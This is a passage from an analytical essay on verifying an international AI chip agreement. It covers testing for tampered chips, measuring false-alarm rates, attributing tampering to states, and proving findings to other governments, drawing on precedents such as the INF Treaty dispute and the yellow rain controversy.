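
A second test can separate most of the altered chips from the innocent ones. It only has to cover the 190 flagged chips, so it can be slow and expensive. Inspectors could, for example, open the enclosure and X-ray the chip. Suppose this test flags 90 per cent of altered chips and 1 per cent of untouched ones. It will then flag 81 of the 90 altered chips and one of the 100 innocent ones, so 99 per cent of the 82 chips still flagged will be altered. The two tests together miss 19 altered chips, compared with 10 for the first test alone, but this matters little if one proven case is enough.

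This works because the two tests make mistakes for different reasons. Suppose heat has cracked half of the innocent seals in the first group, and the second test is just another inspector looking at the same crack. About 50 innocent chips will fail again, and only 62 per cent of the chips that fail both tests will have been altered. Repeating the first test is even less useful if the cause of the failure is permanent. A chip with a weak seal may fail every year, so multiplying 0.001 by itself for three failures in a row, and concluding that the chip is a billion times less likely to be innocent, would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

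Repeating a computation does help with faults that come and go, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing so whenever the result differs greatly from the declared one. They cite two studies that found random memory errors at most about 1 and 30 times, respectively, per billion hours of a device's operation, so the same random error is very unlikely to happen twice. If the discrepancy disappears, a stray particle or a similar accident may have caused it, but if it persists, the chip may be faulty or somebody may have altered it.

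Meta has a more systematic version for finding faulty machines. Salpekar and colleagues removed every source of randomness from a small training job, ran it on many servers, and compared the results. A server whose result differed from the others' was probably defective. Inspectors could use the same approach to find chips that don't compute what they should, though altered firmware might detect the test and behave normally during it.

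The second team also should not know which chips failed the first test. The inspecting party could give it the 190 flagged chips mixed with 190 that passed. If the second team flags 30 of the chips that passed, its test is much less reliable than the inspecting party thought, because the first test should have missed only about ten altered chips in the whole fleet.

### Measuring the false-alarm rate

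The total of 190 is alarming only because the inspectors expected 100, and it would be normal if the real false-alarm rate were 0.19 per cent. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system before relying on it, to find out what the typical false alarms are and where they come from.

A small trial gives only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Suppose the two sides seal 10,000 chips, leave them alone for a year, and get 10 false alarms. The estimated rate is 0.1 per cent, but so few alarms are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.05 and 0.18 per cent, or 48 to 184 false alarms in the full fleet. A later total of 190 would be suspicious but far from conclusive. If they seal 100,000 chips and get 100 false alarms, the range narrows to between 81 and 122, and 190 is well outside it.

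A trial with no false alarms can also be misleading. The sampling formula applies to false alarms too. If their true rate is 0.1 per cent, a trial of 2,995 sealed chips has a 5 per cent chance of producing none. A perfect record on 3,000 chips therefore can't rule out 100 false alarms a year in a fleet of 100,000.

The holder state has a reason to inflate the number of false alarms in the trial. If its technicians handle the seals roughly, the two sides will agree on a high false-alarm rate, and the state can later pass off real tampering as false alarms. The inspecting party can guard against this by running the same trial on its own chips, with seals from the same batches. If the seals fail three times as often in one country as in the other, the two sides can look for the cause before the agreement takes effect.

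The rate will also change. The operators of the cluster behind BlueLM reduced its daily rate of hardware failures from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent by dealing with recurring faults. When Meta added AMD's MI350X accelerators to its fleet, their training-failure rate more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed new problems, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). Seals may likewise improve as technicians learn to fit them, then deteriorate with age. The two sides would therefore need to keep measuring the rate, for instance with sealed control chips under joint guard in each data centre. If the true rate fell to 0.05 per cent and the inspectors still expected 100 flags a year, the state could alter 55 chips and the total would still be about 100.

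## Does a tampered chip show which state was responsible?

When inspectors open an enclosure in a state's data centre and find a chip with a rewired counter, they can be fairly sure somebody altered it. Before other governments punish the state, they will also want to know who altered the chip, and whether the state's own government ordered it or knowingly allowed it.

Each of these findings can fail separately. In the earlier example, inspectors who had found a trace had a 0.7 chance of tying it to the state. That figure could be the product of three chances, rounded to 0.7: a 0.95 chance of showing that the damage was not accidental, then a 0.92 chance of identifying who caused it, and then a 0.8 chance of showing that the government was behind it. A better microscope would improve only the first chance, which is already close to 1.

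In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) make a similar division, describing attribution as reducing uncertainty on three levels. Tactically, investigators work out how the intruders got in. Operationally, they reconstruct the whole attack and ask what kind of attacker could have run it. Strategically, they ask who was responsible and why. Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution "is what states make of it", because it depends on a government's skill and on what is at stake as well as on forensic evidence.

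### Why chips are easier to trace than cyberattacks

A hacker can attack from anywhere and route the attack through computers in several other countries. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes how the US Department of Defense discovered intrusions into military networks in 1998 that came from Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The attackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

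Many writers are now less pessimistic about attributing even cyberattacks. In *Tipping the Scales* (2015), Jon Lindsay argued that serious attacks are easier to attribute than minor ones, because a large operation gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake and the victim more reason to pay for an investigation. Egloff and Smeets argue in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have already attributed much of the significant activity, and that deciding when to do so publicly is harder. Sakellariadis is more doubtful, arguing in *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* that knowing who attacked is not enough to deter attacks, partly because a full analysis takes so long.

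Physical tampering leaves far fewer suspects, because someone has to handle the chip. If the agreement includes a register of serial numbers, the inspecting party knows which organisation should have had the chip. Access records narrow the list further. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring who enters or leaves a data centre and which devices they handle inside.

For example, a seal might pass inspection in January and fail in June, with 60 people entering the hall in between, too many suspects to be useful. But the chip's "all OK" signals stopped for nine hours on 2 April, when only six people were in the hall, and a camera recorded two of them removing a tray. The inspecting party can now ask who employed those two people and who gave them the job.

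Attribution works only if the records are reliable. If the operator keeps the only copy of the camera footage, it can delete the hours when the tampering happened, so both sides need a copy, or at least a hash of each day's recording. The serial number also has to belong to the chip being inspected. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, worry that an attacker with physical access could extract the key that identifies a chip. They propose identifying the chip by features of its hardware instead, and their method recognised up to 100 per cent of chips in small-scale tests.

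Custody is weakest when chips are between owners. A chip that is switched off in a crate can't send "all OK" signals or answer location checks. If a chip waits six weeks in a warehouse and nobody checks the seal on arrival, the shipper and the data centre can each blame the other. A signed check at every handover would prevent this, since whoever accepts a chip with an intact seal becomes responsible for it. CNAS (2025) suggests requiring American exporters to notify the government of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, which would provide part of the necessary record.

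Firmware is an exception, because an attacker can alter it over a network without entering the data hall. Access records then don't help, and investigators face much the same problem as with any other cyberattack.

### What the holder state could say in its defence

The state will probably have an explanation, and some explanations will be true. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of investigative steps. Each step would require more disclosure than the last, and the process would end in a finding of either technical error or malice. Cankaya leaves open how to design a process that would satisfy both sides. Such a process would have to deal with at least five kinds of denial.

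The state's simplest defence is that the damage was an accident or ordinary wear. Inspectors can compare the seal with spares from the same batch, but the chip underneath is usually better evidence, because heat that cracks a seal doesn't also reroute a wire or install firmware that undercounts computation. If the seal is broken but the chip is unaltered, inspectors should usually accept the explanation and replace the seal.

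The state may also not know what happened to its own equipment. Baliga and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that made centrifuges malfunction at Iran's Natanz plant for over a year. During that time the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage.

A government can instead admit the tampering and blame a rogue employee or company. When Volkswagen's emissions cheating came out in 2015, the head of its American business told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible, although dozens of employees had taken part. The best evidence for judging such a claim is the scale of the operation. One technician could alter a single chip on a night shift, but altering 2,048 would keep a whole laboratory busy for weeks, and somebody would have to pay for the equipment, move the chips and explain why so many were missing. Lindsay's point about large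 operations therefore applies well to secret training runs, but much less to the theft of a model through one compromised device.

Even a large operation might belong to a company acting alone. *Honing Cyber Attribution* warns that governments can hide their part in cyberattacks by delegating the work to others. Inspectors would want to find out who paid the company, who used the resulting model, and what the government did once it knew. If the government arrests the managers and lets inspectors interview them, its denial of involvement is more believable than if it classifies the building as a military site. Cankaya avoids the question by designing for the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies work together. That assumption is sensible when deciding how well to guard a data centre, but it doesn't justify punishing a government for something a company did.

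Theft explains a missing chip well, but it is a poor explanation for an altered chip that is back in its rack, since the thief would have had to return it. A theft report counts in the state's favour if the state made it, say, three months before inspectors drew the chip's serial number. If the state first reports the theft an hour after the draw, inspectors should treat the chip as a failed test.

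Sabotage is harder to rule out. A rival's agent might damage chips to make the state look guilty, and governments do frame each other. According to American officials cited by Baliga and colleagues, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

A saboteur trying to frame a state wants inspectors to find the damage, so a conspicuous hole in an enclosure whose counter still works correctly looks more like sabotage or an accident than like cheating. But crude damage proves little, because, as Baliga and colleagues note, an attacker can also pretend to have been framed by an imitator. A state could drill holes in a few of its own chips and then blame foreign agents. The strongest evidence against a claim of sabotage is that the altered chips did weeks of undeclared work, because a saboteur would have had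 to run a secret training job in somebody else's data centre, using the owner's electricity, without the owner noticing.

Finally, the state might say that the manufacturer or the inspecting party planted the change. Inspectors can test part of this claim with reference chips, which both sides choose at random from each delivery and keep under joint guard. If the reference chips contain the same change, somebody probably made it before delivery. If they don't, the strength of the evidence against the state's claim depends on how many chips would have been altered. If the manufacturer had altered 10 per cent of a delivery, a sample of 20 reference chips would have only a 12 per cent chance of including no altered chips. If it had altered 1 per cent, the chance would be 82 per cent, so the state's accusation could still be true.

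The inspecting party can protect itself against accusations of planting evidence by never being alone with a chip. The state's own technicians could open the enclosure while inspectors watch and both sides film. Cankaya also suggests that the holder could require inspection teams to have members from diverse backgrounds who watch each other.

### Iran's explanation of the uranium particles

The IAEA dealt with a denial of this sort in 2023, at Iran's Fordow enrichment plant. Iran had been enriching uranium there to as much as 60 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium is around 90 per cent.

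On 21 January inspectors found that two groups of connected centrifuges were set up in a way "substantially different" from what Iran had declared, according to an Associated Press report carried by Rudaw. Samples they took the next day contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7 per cent. Iran replied that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred, for instance when it began making the 60 per cent product at Fordow in November 2022.

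The inspectors knew which building and centrifuges were involved and who operated them. Good custody records would provide equivalent information for chips. Only Iran's intention was in doubt, and the particles were poor evidence of it. According to the Reuters report in Daily Maverick (2023), such spikes in enrichment can happen by accident, though this one was relatively large. The IAEA had found only particles, with no sign that Iran was stockpiling uranium enriched above 60 per cent.

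At the end of May the IAEA reported that the information Iran had provided was not inconsistent with its explanation, and that it had no further questions for the time being. This is much weaker than a finding that the spike was accidental. A few particles could come either from a test of how quickly Iran could reach a higher level or from a mistake its engineers made while changing the equipment.

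Of the two discoveries, Iran could more easily explain the particles as an accident, because they can form without anybody intending it, while somebody has to reconnect the pipes between centrifuges. An agreement on chips could use this difference by requiring the state to declare certain physical acts in advance, such as opening an enclosure or moving a tray. Inspectors would then only have to prove that the act took place, not why.

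Records made at the time would also help. Continuous enrichment measurements would have shown whether the spike lasted minutes or weeks. Likewise, if a state says the unapproved firmware on a chip was a test version that a technician loaded by mistake, an append-only log could show whether it ran for an afternoon or for the 56 days of a training run.

### Making the holder responsible whatever the intention

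An agreement could avoid most of these arguments by making a state answerable for every altered chip in its custody, whoever altered it. One precedent is the 1972 convention on liability for space objects, under which a launching state pays for damage on the ground whether or not it was at fault.

The argument for holding a state responsible for any tampering with the chips it holds, whoever did it, is that the state is best placed to prevent it. The state controls the building, chooses the staff and can hire more guards. Under this rule, it would also gain nothing by using a contractor it could disown or by avoiding knowledge of what its companies were doing.

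In the earlier example, inspectors would have to show only that somebody had deliberately altered the chip, which they can do 95 per cent of the time. The chance of attribution would rise from 0.7 to 0.95, and the overall chance of punishment from 0.15 to about 0.205, just above the 0.2 needed to deter the state. But that margin disappears if an honest state has more than about a 2.5 per cent chance of being punished for something it didn't do (assuming, as before, that it faces at most one penalty).

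Baliga and colleagues object to a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory. They argue that a server's location is weak evidence of who attacked, so the policy would lead to more retaliation against innocent states. They add that as deterrence reduced the number of real attacks, false alarms would make up a growing share of apparent ones. The objection about location is weaker for chips. A teenager in San Francisco can send an attack through a server in Abu Dhabi, but would have to get inside a guarded hall there to rewire a chip.

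The more serious problem is that the rule gives rivals a reason to frame the holder. If the holder is punished severely for every altered chip, a rival with one agent among the cleaners can do it great harm. The rival also runs less risk than before, because the holder can be punished without anyone finding out who altered the chip, so investigators may not look very hard. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) use a model of blame between states to examine when a mischievous third party or an accident can undermine peace. A state that expects to be blamed unfairly may refuse to join the agreement.

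Much of the benefit would remain if the state holding a tampered chip were presumed responsible unless it could show that somebody else altered it. The state would have a strong reason to keep good access records, and a saboteur would still have to fear an investigation. The automatic consequences could also be modest, such as replacing the chips and accepting a few weeks of extra inspections, so that a rival would gain little by framing a state. Severe penalties could be reserved for cases where there was evidence that the government was involved.

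### When several states could be guilty

Baliga and colleagues show, in a model of cyberattacks, that better evidence of an attack can weaken deterrence if it doesn't also identify who was responsible. The model would also apply to chip tampering wherever several parties had access to the chips, such as in a warehouse, on a ship, or in a data centre that hosts equipment for several countries.

The model has several possible attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal that represents all its evidence. A "null" signal means that everything looks normal. Any other signal points, more or less reliably, to one or more of the possible attackers. The defender can err by seeing an attack where there was none, missing a real one, or blaming the wrong attacker.

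Each attacker compares its gain with the amount by which attacking raises its chance of punishment. This is the earlier condition (d − f) × L > G with the loss L set to 1, except that the defender now decides how readily to punish. The defender gets a benefit y from punishing the guilty party and y − 1, a loss, from punishing an innocent one. It therefore punishes a suspect only when the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is a quarter, it has to be more than 75 per cent sure.

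The probability that a particular state was responsible depends partly on how likely each suspect already was to attack. If one suspect becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack at lower risk. In a chip agreement, one government with a reputation for sabotage would make every holder state's denials more believable, and might tempt some of them to tamper.

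In one of the paper's examples, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran needs to be more than 75 per cent sure who attacked before it retaliates. The table shows what Iran sees when it is attacked, both before and after it improves its detection.

| Attack | Iran notices nothing | Evidence looks Israeli | Evidence looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Israel, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
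| By Israel, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| By Saudi Arabia, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At first, the threat of retaliation deters Israel and Saudi Arabia from attacking when they have little to gain, so Israel attacks in 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50 per cent. Iran retaliates whether the evidence looks Israeli or Saudi. Evidence that looks Israeli has a 76 per cent chance of coming from an Israeli attack, and evidence that looks Saudi always comes from a Saudi attack.

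The improvement means that Iran notices every Israeli attack, but a third of them now look Saudi. Deterrence then collapses in stages:

1. Evidence that looks Saudi is now only 38 per cent likely to come from a Saudi attack, so Iran stops retaliating when it sees it.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer faces retaliation, so it attacks at every opportunity.
3. With more Saudi attacks, evidence that looks Israeli is only 62 per cent likely to come from Israel, so Iran stops retaliating in that case too.
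4. Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

Iran now detects everything Israel does but deters nobody. The numbers were chosen to produce this result, and better detection helps in many other cases. Baliga and colleagues prove that better detection always strengthens deterrence if it is independent of identification, or if the defender can correctly identify who is behind the newly detected attacks. Reducing false alarms also always helps. A sensor that records when somebody opened a shipping crate of chips is therefore a safer investment if the crate also has a signed check at each handover.

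More precise evidence can also weaken deterrence when there is only one suspect. Suppose the US discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use, but can find it in only some of their attacks. When it doesn't find the snippet, it becomes less sure that North Korea was responsible and less willing to retaliate. In the paper's example, North Korea then attacks in a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter. Inspectors who learned to recognise the tool marks of one state's laboratory could face the same difficulty, because the state would point to the absence of those marks on every other altered chip.

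The defender does better if it can commit in advance to how it will respond. In the North Korean case, it could commit to ignoring the absence of the snippet. Baliga and colleagues find that the best commitment can mean retaliating less after ambiguous evidence, because a credible threat to retaliate on strong evidence deters most attacks, so the ambiguous signals that remain are more likely to be false alarms. This supports specifying in a chip agreement which evidence is enough for a severe penalty and which only leads to further inspection. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, add that a defender who can't attribute attacks reliably may still deter some of them by signalling how strongly it could retaliate.

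Baliga and colleagues assume the defender wants to punish the guilty and no one else. A rival government that would be happy to see the holder state punished, guilty or not, doesn't fit the model, and its accusations deserve less trust.

### Chips that have no declared holder

All of this assumes that somebody has admitted to having the chip, and nobody has done so for the large number of chips that smugglers have already moved. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for about 220 simultaneous training runs the size of DeepSeek V3's.

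The figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips, with a 90 per cent range from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Trade records also indicate the scale. Juniewicz finds in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

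A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each company can say it didn't know what the next one would do. In the most prominent current case, press reports cited by Epoch AI say that the Singapore company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but the company continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers.

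Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. He also said he hadn't known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. McGuire notes that senators still couldn't find out how many chips Megaspeed had received. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that American intelligence officials suspect a former Megaspeed executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. Even if they are right, a personal connection wouldn't show that the Chinese government ordered the purchases.

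Restricted chips can sometimes be traced to buyers close to the state. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced such chips using Chinese government records, trade data and company records, and found that universities were among the likely buyers. Epoch AI points out that selling these chips isn't illegal within China. It would therefore be fairly easy to show that the government tolerates the trade, but China has made no promise to prevent it. Under an agreement, states could promise to prevent such trade and accept responsibility for any unregistered chip on their territory.

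For now, investigators can at best use a smuggled chip's serial number to trace it to the last recorded buyer. The US has begun to add more names to those records. On 16 November 2026, it started requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, McGuire reports. Location checks could show sooner when a chip has gone missing. CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing how long chips take to respond to a signal. The researchers still recommend inspections as a follow-up.

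A smuggler can leave a chip disconnected from these checks. The last registered holder then has to explain where it went, but its current user stays unknown and no inspector will examine its seal. A state that can obtain 2,048 unregistered chips has little reason to tamper with registered ones.

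## Can the finding be proved to other governments?

Suppose the inspectors in the earlier example have found an altered counter behind an opened seal, and the access records point to two technicians who both work for a government laboratory. The inspecting party is certain of its finding and asks 30 other governments to join it in imposing sanctions, but none of them had anyone at the inspection. This step had a 0.6 chance of succeeding in the example.

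An official in one of those governments has good reasons to hesitate, because from a distance they can't easily tell a true accusation from a well-prepared false one. The inspecting party may have designed the seal, and it may have learned which chip to examine from a spy it won't discuss. It also competes with the accused state in AI, so it would benefit from sanctions even if the charge were false. The accused state says the photographs are forgeries and lets nobody else into the building.

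### A certificate that anyone can check

Aumann and Lindell's covert model has the same gap. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, illustrate it with two parties, Alice and Bob. If Bob catches Alice cheating, he can't persuade a judge, because he could have forged the whole record of their exchange and nobody could tell the forgery from a real record. A powerful company therefore has little to fear from a customer who catches it cheating.

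Asharov and Orlandi's solution is a certificate, a small piece of data that Bob can produce when he catches Alice cheating. Anyone can check it without asking Bob or Alice for anything else. Whenever an honest party catches a cheater, the check must identify the cheater, and it must be impossible to produce a certificate that identifies an honest party as one. The certificate must also reveal nothing about the honest party's private data.

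Public proof makes being caught more costly, so less detection is needed. With no wrongful punishment, the earlier condition for a cheat who keeps nothing when caught becomes

d > G / (G + L).

Suppose the gain G is 10, and the loss L is 10 if only the inspecting party believes the finding but 50 if everyone does. For deterrence to work, the chance of being caught, d, must exceed 50 per cent in the first case but only 17 per cent in the second. If 1 per cent of the chips are altered and inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine, they must examine 69 chips in the first case and 19 in the second.

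Making Alice sign every message is not enough to let Bob prove to others that she cheated. Suppose Bob can ask for either of two answers, and Alice, who is cheating, can give only the first. If he asks for the second, she breaks off the exchange. Bob will suspect her, but he has no false answer with her signature on it.

Asharov and Orlandi therefore make Alice commit to both answers before Bob's choice can affect what she does. She enters them into a signed oblivious transfer, a procedure that gives Bob the answer he chooses, with her signature, without revealing his choice to her. The signature also covers whether it is the first or second answer. Otherwise Alice could submit the same harmless answer twice, and Bob couldn't prove that he had asked for the other one.

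Signed messages can also harm honest people. To show that a signed message is false, the accuser may have to publish a key that also decrypts the accuser's own secrets. A dishonest accuser might find a different key that turns an innocent message into an incriminating one. Such protocols are difficult to get right, and the later version of *Calling out Cheaters* (2012) corrects a technical problem in the original's construction of the signed transfer.

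### How close can evidence from chips come?

Network taps could come fairly close to this ideal. In Cankaya's design, both sides receive the same hashes, so the holder state can object if any are wrong. Suppose both sides also sign each day's list of hashes, and the state signs any file it produces when challenged. Any government could then check the signatures and confirm for itself that a file doesn't match its hash. The inspecting party could not have forged this evidence without the state's signing key.

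The state could still leave a challenge unanswered, as Alice did. The inspecting party should therefore send its challenges through a third party, with a deadline, so that others can see when the state fails to reply. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusal to cooperate can be grounds for presuming a violation, and that an agreement on AI could also make refusal a violation in itself.

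The state might also refuse to sign a list that contains something it wants to hide. But an objection made on the same day is easier to investigate than a denial three months later. Cankaya wants each tap to combine several simple devices from different supply chains that calculate the same hashes. If devices from both sides agree and only the state objects, other governments have some basis for deciding whom to believe.

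A chip's own signed log is weaker evidence. Any government can check the signature, but it can't check whether the accused state stole the key or the manufacturer kept a copy. If the manufacturer is in the accuser's country, the log can't meet the requirement that nobody can frame an honest party.

A scratched enclosure is even weaker evidence, because anyone with a screwdriver, including an inspector, could have scratched it. Physical fingerprints are better for clearing a state of tampering than for proving that it tampered. The pattern on a seal is very hard to copy, so if it still matches the original, that is strong evidence that nobody disturbed the seal. A mismatch shows only that somebody or something damaged it.

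| Evidence | What another government can check for itself | What the accused state can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| A hash signed by both sides and a signed reply that doesn't match | The whole mismatch | The file was corrupted or the wrong one |
| A signed log from the chip | The signature | Somebody else had the key |
| A seal that still matches | The new reading, if it can send someone | Nothing, since this supports the state |
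| A scratched enclosure | Very little from a photograph | The inspectors did it |
| A spy's report | Usually nothing | The accuser invented it |

An agreement could use this difference by requiring the holder state to show intact seals to a neutral witness regularly. If a seal broke, the parties would at least agree on the last date it was intact, and the inspectors could show that they had not been near it since.

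### When the accuser has to protect its sources

An accuser may have good evidence that it doesn't want to show. The dispute can then last for years, as it did in the American case against Russia's 9M729 missile.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The US had considered Russia in violation since 2014, and in late 2018 its intelligence chief explained why in a briefing, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Coats said Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles that would not be based on land. He said Russia then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to distances under 500 kilometres. Each set of tests could pass as legal on its own,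 so the US had to show that both involved the same missile.

The US privately gave Russia a good deal of detail, which the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) lists as including Russia's own designator for the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. It was slower to provide evidence in public. The Diplomat (2018) suggests that the Obama administration may have held back a "smoking gun" partly because the test programme was complicated.

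According to Coats, Russia denied the charge for five years, made counter-accusations and asked for more information to find out how the US had detected the missile. An innocent state would also want to see the evidence, but a guilty one can use it to hide better next time. The treaty had a Special Verification Commission for such disputes. The Congressional Research Service reports that the two countries raised their concerns there in November 2016 but made no progress.

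Russia acknowledged the missile only after the US published its designator, 9M729, in late 2017, and then said the missile's range was legal. An American compliance report quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* cited Russia's secrecy and its failure to explain the tests as important context. This behavior is some evidence of a violation, but governments keep many legal weapons secret too.

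NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding in December 2018, so the US had persuaded its allies without publishing everything it knew. In January 2019 Russia showed the missile and its launcher to the media, as a photograph published by UNITED24 Media shows, but the display couldn't establish the missile's range. The US left the treaty later that year.

Stronger public evidence came from the war in Ukraine, six years after the treaty ended. A Ukrainian official said that Russia had fired the missile 23 times since August, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). The Jerusalem Post quoted a statement from Ukrainian prosecutors that one of these missiles had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, over twice the treaty's lower limit. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that analysts also reviewed images of debris marked 9M729. Ukraine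 has reasons to accuse Russia, but other governments can examine fragments and an impact site themselves.

Missile flights are visible from outside, but Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't reliably learn the details of each other's computing without cooperation. If a rival does learn something from a spy, it may do best to tell inspectors where to look, so that they can find evidence that doesn't depend on the spy.

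Suppose the agreement lets each side choose 100 chips a year for inspection, in addition to those drawn at random. A spy gives the rival the serial numbers of ten altered chips. If the rival asks for all ten and all prove to be altered, the inspected state will know that someone leaked the numbers. If the rival asks for two of them and picks the other 98 at random, the result can look like luck, because 100 random chips would include one altered chip on average if 1 per cent of the fleet was altered. One proven case may be enough, so the rival loses little by ignoring the other eight.

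### Who examines the chip?

Once inspectors have a suspect chip, other governments must also trust the laboratory that examines it. In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins as weapons in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos had described a yellow rain that made people ill. At first, the physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia in which a University of Minnesota laboratory had found the toxins. The Soviet Union denied the charge and blamed America's use of chemicals in the Vietnam War.

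British and American military laboratories then tested many more samples and failed to confirm the finding. The yellow spots were also full of pollen. American officials suggested the Soviets had added the pollen to help people inhale the poison. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave their nests and defecate in large groups. A United Nations team couldn't visit the sites of the alleged attacks and reached no firm conclusion. The US never withdrew the charge, though many scientists came to reject it.

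The investigation lacked several ordinary precautions. Many people had handled the samples before they reached a laboratory, and the first accusation relied on a single laboratory's result. Investigators also had few comparable leaves from places where nobody had reported an attack. If they had collected more, they might have found the same yellow spots there too.

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had planted tiny chips on circuit boards made by Super Micro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed sources, but there was no sample of the chips. Apple, Amazon and Super Micro denied the story in detail, and American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials.

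Super Micro then hired an outside firm, which tested a sample of boards and found no malicious hardware. The tests couldn't rule out an implant on other boards. Bloomberg stood by its story and published a second one in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Super Micro's shares fell about 40 per cent on the day of the first report, so an accusation can do a lot of damage without proof.

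An agreement on chips could avoid much of this by settling the procedure before anyone makes an accusation. For example:

1. *Baseline.* When the chips arrive, both sides photograph the seals, scan a sample of the chips and keep copies of the images. A third country keeps a hash of each file, so neither side can later edit its copy without the other being able to prove it.
2. *Joint custody.* When inspectors suspect a chip, both sides film it in its rack and watch its removal. They put it in a container with two seals, one from each side, so that neither can open it alone.
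3. *Blind tests.* Representatives of both sides mix the suspect chip with nine untouched chips from the same delivery and give all ten random labels. Laboratories in three countries examine them in turn, using only tests that do no damage, such as X-rays and reading the firmware.
4. *Sealed results.* Each laboratory sends a hash of its report to the third country before seeing the others' reports, so that it can't adjust its answer to agree with theirs.
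5. *Destructive tests.* If opening the chip is necessary, both sides attend, and this comes last.

A laboratory that guessed would have a one in ten chance of picking the suspect chip. The chance that all three would pick it by guessing is one in a thousand, so a government that doesn't fully trust any of the laboratories could still trust their combined result. This assumes that nobody tells the laboratories which chip is suspect and that it has no visible scratches that would identify it.

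Inspectors cannot divide a chip and keep part of it for a later dispute, the way anti-doping laboratories can with a urine sample. If they find six altered chips, they can send three to laboratories and leave three in the sealed container. If they find only one, they have to rely on copies of the scans, and a destructive test may make a second opinion impossible.

The procedure can show that a chip is altered, but not that the alteration happened before the inspectors arrived. Joint custody therefore has to begin at the rack. In the yellow rain case, even a perfect laboratory could not have made up for the leaf's missing custody record.

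The accused state may also object that the laboratories will learn its secrets. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. A suspect chip's firmware might contain military software, and the manufacturer may not want foreign laboratories to scan the chip's design. The first tests will reveal much less if they report only whether the chip matches the baseline.

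### When the accused has to prove there is nothing there

In 2025 China questioned whether Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained hidden means of tracking it or turning it off. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company on 31 July and told it to explain the "backdoor safety risks" and hand over relevant materials, according to Fortune (2025). TRT World reports that the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and statements by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature.

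Neither point shows that the H20 had such a function. The regulator's notice identified no circuit or firmware that other engineers could examine. The Express Tribune reports that a social media account linked to Chinese state media later claimed the chips could be shut down through a hardware back door.

Nvidia denied the charge. Its article *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such features would help hackers, and cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. This explains why Nvidia might not want a back door. The article also calls for "independent validation" of products in general, but it doesn't offer China a way to validate this one. The Chinese state newspaper People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia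 must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*.

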